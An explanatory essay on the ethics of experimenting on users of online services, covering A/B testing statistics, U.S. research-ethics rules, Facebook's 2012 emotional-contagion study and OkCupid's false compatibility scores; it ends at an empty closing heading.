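# The ethics of manipulating what users see: persuasion, engagement optimisation and experiments on users

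## How services test what users see, and the rules for research on people

The companies that run social networks, search engines, chatbots and other online services use experiments to make many of their decisions about what each user sees. A company shows two groups of users different versions of a page, compares what the groups do, and keeps the version that scores better on a measure the company has chosen. Most users don't know they are taking part. The practice raises the question of when tuning a service to change what people do amounts to manipulating them. A university psychologist who alters what people experience to learn how they think, feel or behave normally needs their consent and a committee's approval before starting. It isn't obvious when a company that does something similar to millions of customers should need the same.

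A company can't avoid influencing its users, because it has to show them something. Suppose the accounts that a user follows publish 500 posts in a day and the user has time for 50. Some rule must pick the 50. Showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post all day, and posts that went up just before the user opened the app. Chatbots have no natural default either, because their developers have to decide how long the answers run, how warm they sound, and how readily the chatbot contradicts the user. Since no version is neutral, the useful questions are what goal the company uses to choose between versions and how much users know about it.

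### From random assignment to a launch decision

An A/B test assigns users at random to two or more versions of a service, called arms, and compares what they do. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the method, describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by moving the first line of the ad's text into them. The idea stayed in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer coded it and showed it to a random share of users. Within hours the new layout was earning so much money that it set off an alert, which usually means a bug such as double billing. But there was no bug, and revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, while Bing's measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

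In a test like that one, the company picks a change and something to compare it with, usually the existing version, called the control. Software then sorts users into groups, called arms, often by running each user's ID through a scrambling function whose output is unrelated to the user's characteristics. Users keep their assignment, so someone who comes back the next day sees the same version. The service logs what people in each arm do, and analysts use the logs to calculate a metric, such as revenue per user or the share of users who return each day. They subtract the control's average from the new version's average, work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, and decide whether to launch the change to everyone.

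Random assignment lets services attribute a difference between groups to the change being tested. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example of how comparisons without it can mislead. Microsoft found that Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users encounter more errors and crashes and also cancel less, not because crashes make people loyal. If Microsoft had assigned crashes at random, both groups would have had about the same proportion of heavy users, and the spurious link would have disappeared.

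The choice of metric matters at least as much as the statistics. Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, time spent or daily return, is easy to log over a week or two, but it is much harder to measure in that time whether users are better off. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that a search engine can get more queries when its results get worse, because people who don't find an answer search again. They recommend that a company agree on one overall criterion that weighs several metrics and predicts long-term success. For a search engine, they favour repeat visits. That seems reasonable for search, where people have alternatives and come back if the results were good. It works less well for a feed or a chatbot that people open out of habit, since an analyst can't tell from a count of visits whether they are satisfied or find it hard to stop.

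### What a million users per arm can reveal

Take a service that puts one million users in each of two arms and measures daily return. In the control arm 40.0% of users return, and with the new version 40.4% do. Could that be luck? Each user either returns or doesn't, so the variance for a single user is p(1 − p), where p is the share who return. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is then

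√(0.400 × 0.600 / 1,000,000 + 0.404 × 0.596 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.4 points is almost six times as large. A 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.54 points, and if the two versions were really equivalent, a gap this big would turn up less than once in a hundred million tests.

With 1,000 users per arm, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, too large for anyone to see the effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a test with a hundred times as many users can detect effects a tenth of the size. Experimenters plan around statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and Kohavi and Longbotham give 80% as a common target. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point effect here, the service needs about 236,000 users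 in each arm. Few psychology laboratories could recruit that many people, but Kohavi and Longbotham say large sites may have hundreds of thousands or millions of users in a test.

On a given day, the new version brings back one extra person in every 250, a difference no one in the test would notice. On a service with 100 million users, that is 400,000 more people a day, and the company can add this gain to others. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that key metrics mostly improve through many small changes of 0.1% to 2%. At Bing, several hundred people worked to raise a single metric by 2% a year through the combined effects of everything they launched. They tried thousands of variations. Some would look good by luck, so they reran the winners before counting them. As of 2020, companies including Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter ran thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year.

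Practitioners argue, with good reason, that they need to test changes because they are bad at predicting which ones will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. A company that launches a change to everyone without testing it still takes a risk with its users, and learns less from the outcome. But a company that keeps whatever raises the metric doesn't need to know why it rose. A change that brings people back passes the test whether it made the service more useful or made them worry about missing something, even if nobody at the company intended to cause that worry.

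### The rules for research on people

The American rules for research on people grew out of abuses. In the Tuskegee study, researchers followed poor, rural Black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to work out the ethics of such research, and the commission set out its conclusions in *The Belmont Report* (1979). It named three principles:

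- Respect for persons: treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and protect those who are less able to.
- Beneficence: do not harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as you can.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and don't pick subjects because they are easy to get hold of or to manipulate.

The requirement for informed consent comes mainly from respect for persons. Informed consent means freely agreeing to take part in research after being told what it involves and what the risks are. The commission recognised that full disclosure would ruin some studies, since people who know what a psychologist is looking for may behave differently. It accepted incomplete disclosure if the research needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing, which means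 telling participants afterwards what was done and why. The commission also asked researchers to distinguish between disclosure that would invalidate a study and disclosure that would merely inconvenience them. This distinction applies to online experiments, where asking a million people for consent would be inconvenient but might not invalidate the results.

The Belmont principles underlie the Common Rule, a federal regulation titled *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A person becomes a human subject when, among other things, an investigator gathers information about them through an intervention, which can include manipulating the person's environment for research purposes. Reordering someone's feed to study their reactions would easily fit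 that description. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), must approve such research before it starts unless an exemption applies. The board needs at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no tie to the institution.

The regulation does not define "generalizable knowledge", which causes most of the difficulty with online experiments. Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College (SMWC) advises in its guidance that each institution write its own definition. An A/B test is systematic, so whether it counts as research depends on what the tester is trying to learn. When Google compared 41 shades of blue on its results pages, it presumably wanted a colour for those pages, which makes this a product test, an experiment run to decide which version of a service to offer. An Amazon test is harder to classify. The company slowed its site by 100 milliseconds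 and saw sales fall by 1%. The finding was useful to Amazon, but it is also a general fact about shoppers that Kohavi, Tang and Xu now teach to other companies.

Even for research that the Common Rule covers, consent is not absolute. A board may waive it if all of these conditions hold:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
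- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do without the identifying details;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is awkward to apply to online services because companies may already adjust people's feeds every day. A researcher can then argue that one more adjustment adds no risk beyond that of ordinary life, and the argument gets stronger the more adjusting the companies do. A separate exemption covers brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults, but only if the subjects agree beforehand to take part and, where the researcher plans to mislead them about the study, to being misled.

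These rules fitted computing research poorly, because researchers often work on a network or a program and affect people only indirectly. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the Belmont principles to this setting. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, but the report does not represent the department's position. It kept the three principles and added respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should comply with the law, be open about methods and results, and be accountable for what they do. It also proposed considering whether a project could harm people at all, and not only whether it has "human subjects" in the technical sense. The guidance is meant for corporate researchers as well as academics, but there is no means of enforcing it.

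Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues advise ethics boards to consider whether users have authorised research by accepting a website's terms of service. But they also hold that consent to one research purpose doesn't carry over to another, and that people must be free to withdraw without penalty. A blanket clause that users can refuse only by giving up the service is unlikely to meet either condition. Members of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, a group of scholars funded by the National Science Foundation, were blunter. They wrote in their *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* that notice consisting only of consent to a user agreement "is not meaningful protection".

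### Why a company's own test usually falls outside

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't bind a company that experiments on its own website with its own money, even if the experiment is plainly psychology. The company can often also argue that it only wanted to choose between two versions and had no interest in generalisable knowledge, but it rarely needs that argument. The position changes if the project takes federal money or involves a university whose own obligations extend to the work. State and foreign protections may also apply, since the Common Rule leaves them in place.

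According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), a trade article prompted by Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions, President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments were among those who favoured widening the Common Rule to close this gap. The prevailing view was that covering all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the studies in question carry little risk. The revised rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), did not extend even to clinical trials without federal funding. The signatories of the Council's letter disagreed about whether the Common Rule should apply to data science at all.

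The ethical principles cover more than the law does, though how much more is unclear. The Belmont commission contrasted research with practice, which it mostly defined as interventions designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client. An A/B test meant to raise a company's revenue doesn't seem to fit that definition well. The commission's general rule was that an activity with any element of research needs review. But it had medicine and behavioural science in mind, and in a footnote it declined to set policy for social experimentation, leaving that to a successor body.

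In the meantime, companies mostly judge their own tests. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest that an experimenter ask whether the company could launch the change to all users without an experiment, and whether it would have a public relations problem if a newspaper described the test. On the first question, they reason that a company that may impose a change on everyone may also try it on some people first. This reasoning applies to many ordinary tests, but it fits Amazon's slowdown less well, since a retailer would hardly launch a slower site on purpose. The newspaper question would rule out some bad tests too, but it measures only embarrassment, so a harmful test that sounds dull would pass.

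### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Anyone who thinks consent should be free needs some idea of what would make it unfree, and this also applies to the choices people make inside an app. Persuasion is influence that gives a person reasons they can inspect and reject. For example, a man who wants his sister to lend him $2,000 persuades her if he shows her his new job contract and a repayment date and lets her judge whether they are good enough.

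A brother coerces his sister if he threatens to tell her employer about an old arrest unless she pays. The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt and intentional threat of harm, made to get someone to comply. The sister fully understands her situation, but the threat means that refusing could harm her.

Now suppose he waits to ask her until the week of their mother's funeral, when he knows she feels guilty about having moved away. He is counting on her guilt to make her agree before she has thought about the money, though he hasn't threatened her and everything he tells her may be true. Most people would call this manipulation. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and people who hold different ones can reach opposite verdicts on the same case. The commission, writing about the pressures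 that can undermine consent, thought it "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

Software makes the boundary harder to find, because so much of its influence involves neither reasons nor threats. People buy more when a page loads a tenth of a second faster, and they don't notice why. Hardly anyone thinks a fast page manipulates its visitors, although "bypassing judgement", read literally, would cover it. Many people would object to a notification timed for the hour when a user tends to feel lonely, though it also offers no reasons and makes no threat. Either change could produce the 0.4-point gain in daily return from the worked example, and an analyst looking only at that metric couldn't tell them apart.

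## Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, without telling them, to find out whether the emotions in friends' posts affected what users wrote themselves. The experiment became widely known in June 2014, after *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student when the experiment ran.

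Kramer and colleagues were studying emotional contagion, in which one person picks up another's mood without noticing. Psychologists had already produced it in laboratories, mostly between people interacting directly. Kramer and colleagues wanted to know whether it also happens when someone only reads posts addressed to nobody in particular. Some researchers expected instead that friends' good news would make readers feel worse about their own lives.

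### Withholding posts by their emotional words

Facebook sorted posts with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words by category, including emotional ones. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the News Feed, Facebook's main list of friends' updates, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. An omitted post could appear the next time the user loaded the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Facebook did not add emotional posts to anyone's feed or interfere with private messages.

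On Facebook, 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative words. Withholding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removes 4.68% of the feed, compared with 2.24% for the negative posts. Since losing posts of any kind might change how people write, Kramer and colleagues gave each experimental group its own control group, from which Facebook withheld the same share of posts at random. Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people who posted at least once during the week.

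Kramer later described this as deprioritising "a small percentage of content", in a statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). That description is accurate for users near the bottom of the range. At 90%, someone in the positive arm would have lost about 42% of all posts at each viewing (0.9 × 46.8%), and someone in the negative arm about 20%. Galen Panger, who criticised the study's design while a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, points out that the paper gives neither the average share of posts withheld nor how it varied between users.

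### One positive word in a thousand

The researchers compared the words in people's own status updates with those in the matching control group's updates. The two middle columns show the changes in percentage points of all the words a person wrote.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | 96.7% |
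| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% |

When people saw fewer positive posts, they used one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The participants wrote about 122 million words during the week of the experiment, or roughly 200 each, so the drop was about one positive word for every five people.

Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Here d was 0.02 for the largest effects. *In defense of Facebook*, by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, compared this to a treatment that made the average American man a twentieth of an inch taller. Facebook could detect so small an effect only because each comparison included some 310,000 people. With a sample that large, the standard error of d is about 0.0036, so an effect of 0.02 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

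Two of the printed statistics look wrong. For the rise in positive words, Kramer and colleagues print t = 2.19 and P < 0.003, where t is the effect divided by its standard error and P is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true effect were zero. With so many participants, a t of 2.19 gives a P of about 0.03, ten times the printed limit. They also print d = 0.001 for the rise in negative words, where t = 2.71. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2t/√n, with n the number of people in both groups together:

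2 × 2.71 / √310,000 ≈ 0.01

The same formula reproduces their other three values of d, so this one probably has an extra zero. They repeat the value in their discussion, arguing that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

The error in P weakens the argument more. The researchers made four comparisons, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a P below 0.0125 (0.05 divided by 4) for each. The rise in positive words does not meet that threshold, yet the researchers use it as their example when arguing that their subjects were not simply copying the tone of what they read. The rise in negative words, at P = 0.007, would still meet the threshold.

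### Why word counts say little about mood

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence "our own moods", but they measured only the words in users' posts, using a program called LIWC that ignores how words combine in a sentence. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (Meyer, 2014) reports an objection from John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, that LIWC would give "I am not happy" a positive score because of the word "happy". Grohol thought the program better suited to novels and essays than to posts of a line or two. Such errors should affect the experimental and control groups about equally, so they are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

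A harder objection to answer is that people choose what to post, so their posts may not reflect their feelings. Yarkoni imagines a user who opens Facebook to write about a great day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died. The user might drop the cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any sadder. The measured effect was so small that a few such decisions among many thousands of people could account for it.

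Later research gives good reason to doubt that counting emotion words measures how people feel. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word frequencies with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so word counts accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in how people felt. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, asked young adults repeatedly during the day how they felt. Their answers neither predicted the emotion words they used on Facebook nor were predicted by them. Human judges also rated how emotional the same people's posts were, and these ratings consistently predicted the people's feelings, so the posts evidently held information about mood that the counting missed.

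Kramer had some evidence for the method from earlier work, which linked word counts to scores on a life-satisfaction questionnaire. But that work used an average of 244 status updates per person, according to Panger, whereas the 2012 experiment had about five.

People might also match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues thought that their cross-effects ruled out such mimicry as a full explanation, since someone who sees fewer negative posts and merely imitates the rest has no obvious reason to write more positive words. Panger replies that removing one kind of post raises the other kind's share of the feed. If Facebook withholds half of the positive posts in a user's feed, negative posts go from 22.4% of the feed to 22.4 / 76.6, or about 29%, and a user who imitates the feed will sound more negative. This calculation assumes that no post is both positive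 and negative. Kramer acknowledged in an email to Panger that some were both, but didn't know how many. Unless the overlap was large, mimicry could still explain all four results.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked people directly how they felt in two large randomised experiments before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported a 0.060 standard deviation improvement on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. Quitting a service is a different treatment from reading a filtered version of it, so these figures can't confirm or refute emotional contagion. They do make it unlikely that one week of missing posts changed the average user's mood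 by much. A few users could still have reacted badly in 2012, and neither experiment shows how many did.

### Two descriptions of the same week

Kramer and colleagues present their study first as a product test and then as a psychological experiment. They introduce it as one of the tests that Facebook continually runs on its ranking algorithm, in this case "A test of whether posts with emotional content are more engaging." They then present the same week's data as the first experimental evidence of emotional contagion on a massive scale.

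The experiment did provide an answer to the product question. People wrote less when their feeds contained less emotion, and those who lost positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group. Someone who writes 200 words a week would write six or seven fewer, whereas their use of positive words would fall by only a fifth of a word. Meyer remarked that Facebook now knew at least one thing it could adjust if it wanted people to post more. But the paper's hypotheses and main analyses concern emotional contagion. Its authors justify their interest in small effects on public health grounds, and they don't mention any resulting change to the News Feed.

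Kramer's explanation, quoted in Fortune (2014), included both purposes. The team wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' positive posts leave people feeling bad or left out, and was also concerned that friends' negativity might make people avoid Facebook. Kramer admitted that the paper had not stated these motives clearly. *Facebook's Sandberg sorta apologizes for news-feed experiment* (Kell, 2014) reports that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, described the study only as part of the research that companies regularly do to test products, and said that Facebook had communicated it poorly.

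How the experiment is described matters because the Common Rule requires review and consent only for work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. As a product test, the experiment needed nobody's permission, yet it was also published as psychology in a leading journal. This need not have been bad faith, since a company can want to know the same thing for two reasons. But almost anything a company learns about its users is useful to its product, so if a product purpose were enough to remove a researcher's duties, almost no company experiment would have them. Even Yarkoni (2014), in the follow-up post *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, thought it a bad idea to define research by the intentions of the people doing it.

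### The data policy as consent

The paper deals with consent in two sentences. According to the paper, the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software counted the words and no researcher read anyone's posts, and users gave informed consent by accepting that policy when they opened an account. The use of software addresses concerns about privacy, but not the objection that Facebook changed what users saw.

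Facebook's data use policy did not mention research at the time of the experiment. *In re: Facebook*, a case page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sets out the September 2011 version, which listed uses such as keeping the site safe, measuring the effectiveness of advertisements and suggesting friends. Facebook added "data analysis, testing, research and service improvement" in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reports that the company called the suggestion that it had acted without permission "complete fiction". It said it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and enhance its services, whether or not the policy used the word "research".

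That reply may be adequate as a reading of the contract, though EPIC disagreed and filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, and other critics argued that the study was illegal. But permission to use someone's data to improve a service falls well short of informed consent to an experiment. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, quote a minimum standard from the law professor James Grimmelmann: describe the research, disclose foreseeable risks, give people someone to contact, and let them opt out without penalty. Even if the 2011 policy had included the word "research", it would not have described this study or its risks, and users can't opt out of an experiment they have never heard of.

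### Cornell's reasons and the journal's concern

Two of the three authors, Hancock and Guillory, had been at Cornell, but the university's institutional review board did not review the experiment. In a statement that The Laboratorium reproduces, Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had access only to the results, never to users' data. The board concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research, so no review was necessary. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped write the paper.

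The paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. If the Cornell researchers helped design an experiment on people before it ran, it seems odd to treat them as if they had only analysed an existing dataset. "Initial discussions" could mean anything from a passing remark to planning the whole experiment. Yarkoni thought the ethics depended on how the study came about. In his view, the authors had done nothing wrong if Facebook had conceived and run the study for its own reasons and decided later to publish, but they had behaved unethically if the idea came from outside and they had deliberately avoided review, even if they technically followed the rules. The public statements don't settle which of these happened.

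PNAS required authors to get approval from their review board, and to name the board and confirm informed consent in the paper. The paper names no board. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited it, first told The Atlantic that the authors had reported approval from their local board, apparently because Facebook manipulates feeds all the time. She then clarified, in Meyer's account, that their letter had mentioned approval for a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell then issued a statement saying that review had been judged unnecessary. Fiske had chaired such a board for a decade and did not think a journal should second-guess one. Cornell's original announcement had also named the Army Research Office as a funder, which would have mattered because federal funding can make a study subject to the Common Rule. Cornell later corrected the announcement to say that the study had no external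 funding.

In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the decision to publish, arguing that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using them. He was nevertheless concerned that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. PNAS did not retract the paper.

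Facebook was outside the regulation, Cornell considered its researchers uninvolved, and PNAS deferred to Cornell. Each decision had a rationale, but together they meant that no independent committee judged the experiment while it could still be changed. Facebook said it had a strong internal review process, though Kramer conceded that its practices had "come a long way" since 2012.

### Whether Facebook should have asked

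Yarkoni defends the experiment by arguing that its effect was small and that Facebook removed some emotional posts but added none, so users saw nothing they would not have seen anyway. Facebook always has to select posts, and Puschmann and Bozdag cite a company figure of about 300 chosen from an average of 1,500. Yarkoni adds that companies run thousands of such experiments to raise revenue, and that basic science is a better motive than most. Since friends, mothers and bosses also try to change people's behaviour, Yarkoni argues for asking whether the influence serves the person's interests.

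Part of this defence, in Yarkoni's first post, rested on the assumption that most people knew Facebook was constantly adjusting what they saw. After two days of reading reactions, Yarkoni wrote that this was clearly wrong and that a surprisingly large number had no idea. This doesn't weaken the argument about risk, since filtering is no more dangerous to people who don't know about it, but it undermines any claim that users had tacitly accepted experiments by using the site.

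Critics also objected to judging the risk by the result. A reader of Yarkoni's first post pointed out that nobody knew the effect would be small until the study was over, and asked what it might have done to someone contemplating suicide. Yarkoni answered that no study could meet that standard, because researchers never know their results in advance. Review boards assess what is likely and compare it with the risks of ordinary life, which on Facebook already include news of deaths and illness. That is a fair account of how minimal risk works. But someone has to estimate the risk beforehand, and the people who want to run the experiment have an interest in a low estimate, which suggests why the critics wanted independent review. An outside board could have asked whether any user needed to lose 90% of their friends' positive posts, or whether Facebook could leave out people who seemed distressed.

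Yarkoni argued that many review boards would have waived consent without hesitation, because the risk was minimal and asking users was impracticable. In Yarkoni's view, Facebook's internal policy probably ruled out asking, and doing so would have made the experiment suspect because the manipulation would no longer have been random. But the claim that asking was impracticable is open to doubt. Facebook could have told people that it would filter their feeds for one of the next ten weeks, and let them refuse, without saying which week or what it would filter. Some would have declined, making the sample less representative, but the company could still have assigned the rest at random. If inconvenience and a less representative sample excused researchers from asking for consent, they would hardly ever have to ask.

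The paper reporting the experiment mentions no debriefing, although debriefing participants afterwards would not have harmed the science. Puschmann and Bozdag describe a suggestion that Facebook email participants the results, with a link to the happy and sad moments they had missed. Hancock also came to favour telling users after an experiment and giving them someone to contact. Yarkoni thought a review board would almost certainly have asked for some kind of debriefing.

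Professional ethicists disagreed about the experiment. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and 32 co-signatories wrote in Nature that it was not an egregious breach of ethics or law, according to EPIC. They thought it made no sense to let companies study users for profit and then penalise one for sharing what it learned. But they were divided over consent, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Some thought the study fell within users' reasonable expectations and needed no explicit consent. Others relied on the low added risk and the danger that asking for consent would bias the results. Yarkoni's discovery about what users knew weakens the argument from users' expectations much more than the argument from risk and bias.

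Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory?*, entirely reject the defence that the experiment had little impact. They draw on philosophers who call influence manipulative if people do not undergo it voluntarily and the influencer conceals the aim. By that standard, an effect of only one word in a thousand does not excuse the experiment, and much everyday ranking would also be manipulative. Critics of the experiment may accept this, but their complaint would then no longer be about this study in particular.

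Yarkoni also predicted that the outcry would not stop companies from experimenting and would only make them publish less. Twelve years later, *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent researchers are still severely constrained in running experiments on platforms. That fits the prediction, but platforms also have commercial and legal reasons for keeping outsiders away, and the paper does not attribute the constraints to the 2014 outcry.

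### An earlier experiment on 253 million users

Facebook had withheld posts for research before, on a far larger scale. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) studied how much people's friends influence which web links they share. Friends often share the same links simply because they have similar interests and read the same sites. To separate influence from similarity, the researchers took pairs of one user and one link and randomly chose whether the link would appear in the user's feed as normal or never appear there.

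The experiment ran for seven weeks from August 2010 and included 253,238,367 people, about half of everyone who used Facebook in a month. Users who could see a friend's link in their feed shared it 0.191% of the time, roughly seven times the 0.025% rate for those who could not. Close friends had more influence individually, but acquaintances, or "weak ties", were so much more numerous that they accounted for most of the sharing the feed caused.

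This study drew far less protest than the emotions experiment did in 2014, though it had many of the features that people later objected to. Bakshy and colleagues mention neither consent nor ethical review. About 13% of their subjects were 17 or younger. One author worked at the University of Michigan, another had been a student there for part of the research, and they acknowledge support from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. The case for applying the Common Rule therefore seems stronger for this experiment than for the one on emotions.

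The link experiment changed less of what each person saw than the emotion study did. It covered about 1.17 billion pairs of users and links, or fewer than five per user, and Facebook hid the link in roughly two-thirds of them. The average subject therefore lost about three links in seven weeks, while some users in the emotion study lost a large part of their feed every time they looked. Hiding a link to a news story also doesn't seem like an attempt to make anyone sad.

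Publicity may explain some of the contrast, since the earlier paper appeared at a computing conference and was about how information spreads. The public mood may also have changed. *Untangling research and practice*, an essay on the controversy, attributes the anger of 2014 to growing discomfort with "big data" and argues that the debate about review boards and consent missed what had upset people. The comparison partly supports that view, because Facebook didn't ask for consent in either case, so the lack of it can't by itself explain why only one caused an outcry.

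## OkCupid's false match scores and the question of legality

On 28 July 2014, about a month after Facebook's emotion experiment became news, the dating site OkCupid described three experiments on its own users in a blog post by its co-founder Christian Rudder, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). Two of them hid parts of people's profiles, and the third showed users compatibility scores that OkCupid believed to be false. Facebook had left out posts but had not told users anything untrue, so the OkCupid case raises a separate ethical objection and a separate legal one.

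### Hidden photos, hidden text and false scores

On 15 January 2013 OkCupid removed every photo from its site for seven hours to publicise a blind-date app. Traffic fell by more than 80% that day, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Marginal Revolution's *When OKCupid abolished photos for one day* (2014) reports that the users who stayed replied to first messages 44% more often than usual and swapped contact details sooner. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started blind, which Rudder writes "melted away". OkCupid compared the day with a normal Tuesday and did not assign users at random, so the extra replies may only reflect the sort of people who keep using a dating site without photos.

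In another test, OkCupid took a small sample of profiles and hid their text half the time it showed them to other users. Users rated a profile much the same with or without its text. Rudder concluded that the text accounts for less than 10% of what people think of each other.

The false scores concerned OkCupid's "match percentage", its estimate of how well two people suit each other. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, explains the calculation. Users answer questions, say how they would like a partner to answer, and give each question a weight, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". Suppose Ben's answers earn 90% of the points that Ann has allotted, and Ann's answers earn 40% of Ben's. Their score is the square root of the product:

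√(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60, or 60%

OkCupid then lowers the score if the two have answered few of the same questions.

OkCupid took pairs of users whose true match score was 30% and told some of them it was 90%. Malysz reports that users who saw the true score sent a first message 14.2% of the time, and about 10% of those messages led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of at least four messages. For users who saw the false score, the rates were 16.9% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 14 conversations per thousand pairs with the true score and 29 with the false one, so the lie made conversations about twice as likely between people OkCupid considered a bad match.

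OkCupid then widened the test to pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90%, and showed them a score at random, which was wrong two-thirds of the time (Wade, 2014, *Does Homogamy Matter*). Good matches who saw their true score had a 20% chance of a conversation (Quartz, *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*). The chance fell when OkCupid told good matches that they were only 30% compatible (The Register, 2014). Rudder wrote that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", which implies that the rate for good matches shown 30% was close to the 17% for bad matches shown a false 90%.

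Rudder published no sample sizes. If each rate came from 200 first messages, the gap between 10% and 17% would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the gap between 17% and 20% would need about 1,300 messages in each group. Rudder also claimed that the suggestion of a good match made people "actually like each other", but four messages are weak evidence of that. One of Wade's readers objected that they amount to less than a single date. People who trust the site may simply give a supposed 90% match more of a chance before losing interest.

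### Whether OkCupid needed to lie

OkCupid's match scores predicted which pairs would talk and exchange contact details, but the users had seen the scores. It was sensible to ask whether the algorithm was finding compatible people or whether people were getting on because OkCupid said they would. In *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), a radio interview two days after the post, Rudder said that if random scores had done better than the real ones, the company's "whole reason for existence" would have been in doubt.

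OkCupid could have answered the question by hiding the score from some users, just as it had hidden profile text to find out how much the text mattered. If pairs with a true score of 90% still talked more than pairs with 30% when neither person could see the score, the algorithm must be measuring something real. Comparing good matches who saw their score with good matches who didn't would then show how much seeing it added. Users would have noticed the missing score and might have behaved differently because of it, but OkCupid could have told them it was trying out pages without scores.

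A test with hidden scores would not have shown how much a false 90% score can improve a bad match. That effect is interesting as evidence of human suggestibility, but OkCupid didn't need to measure it to decide whether its algorithm worked. The false scores would therefore have been hard to justify even under the Belmont commission's condition that incomplete disclosure be necessary for the research.

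### Deception and lack of consent

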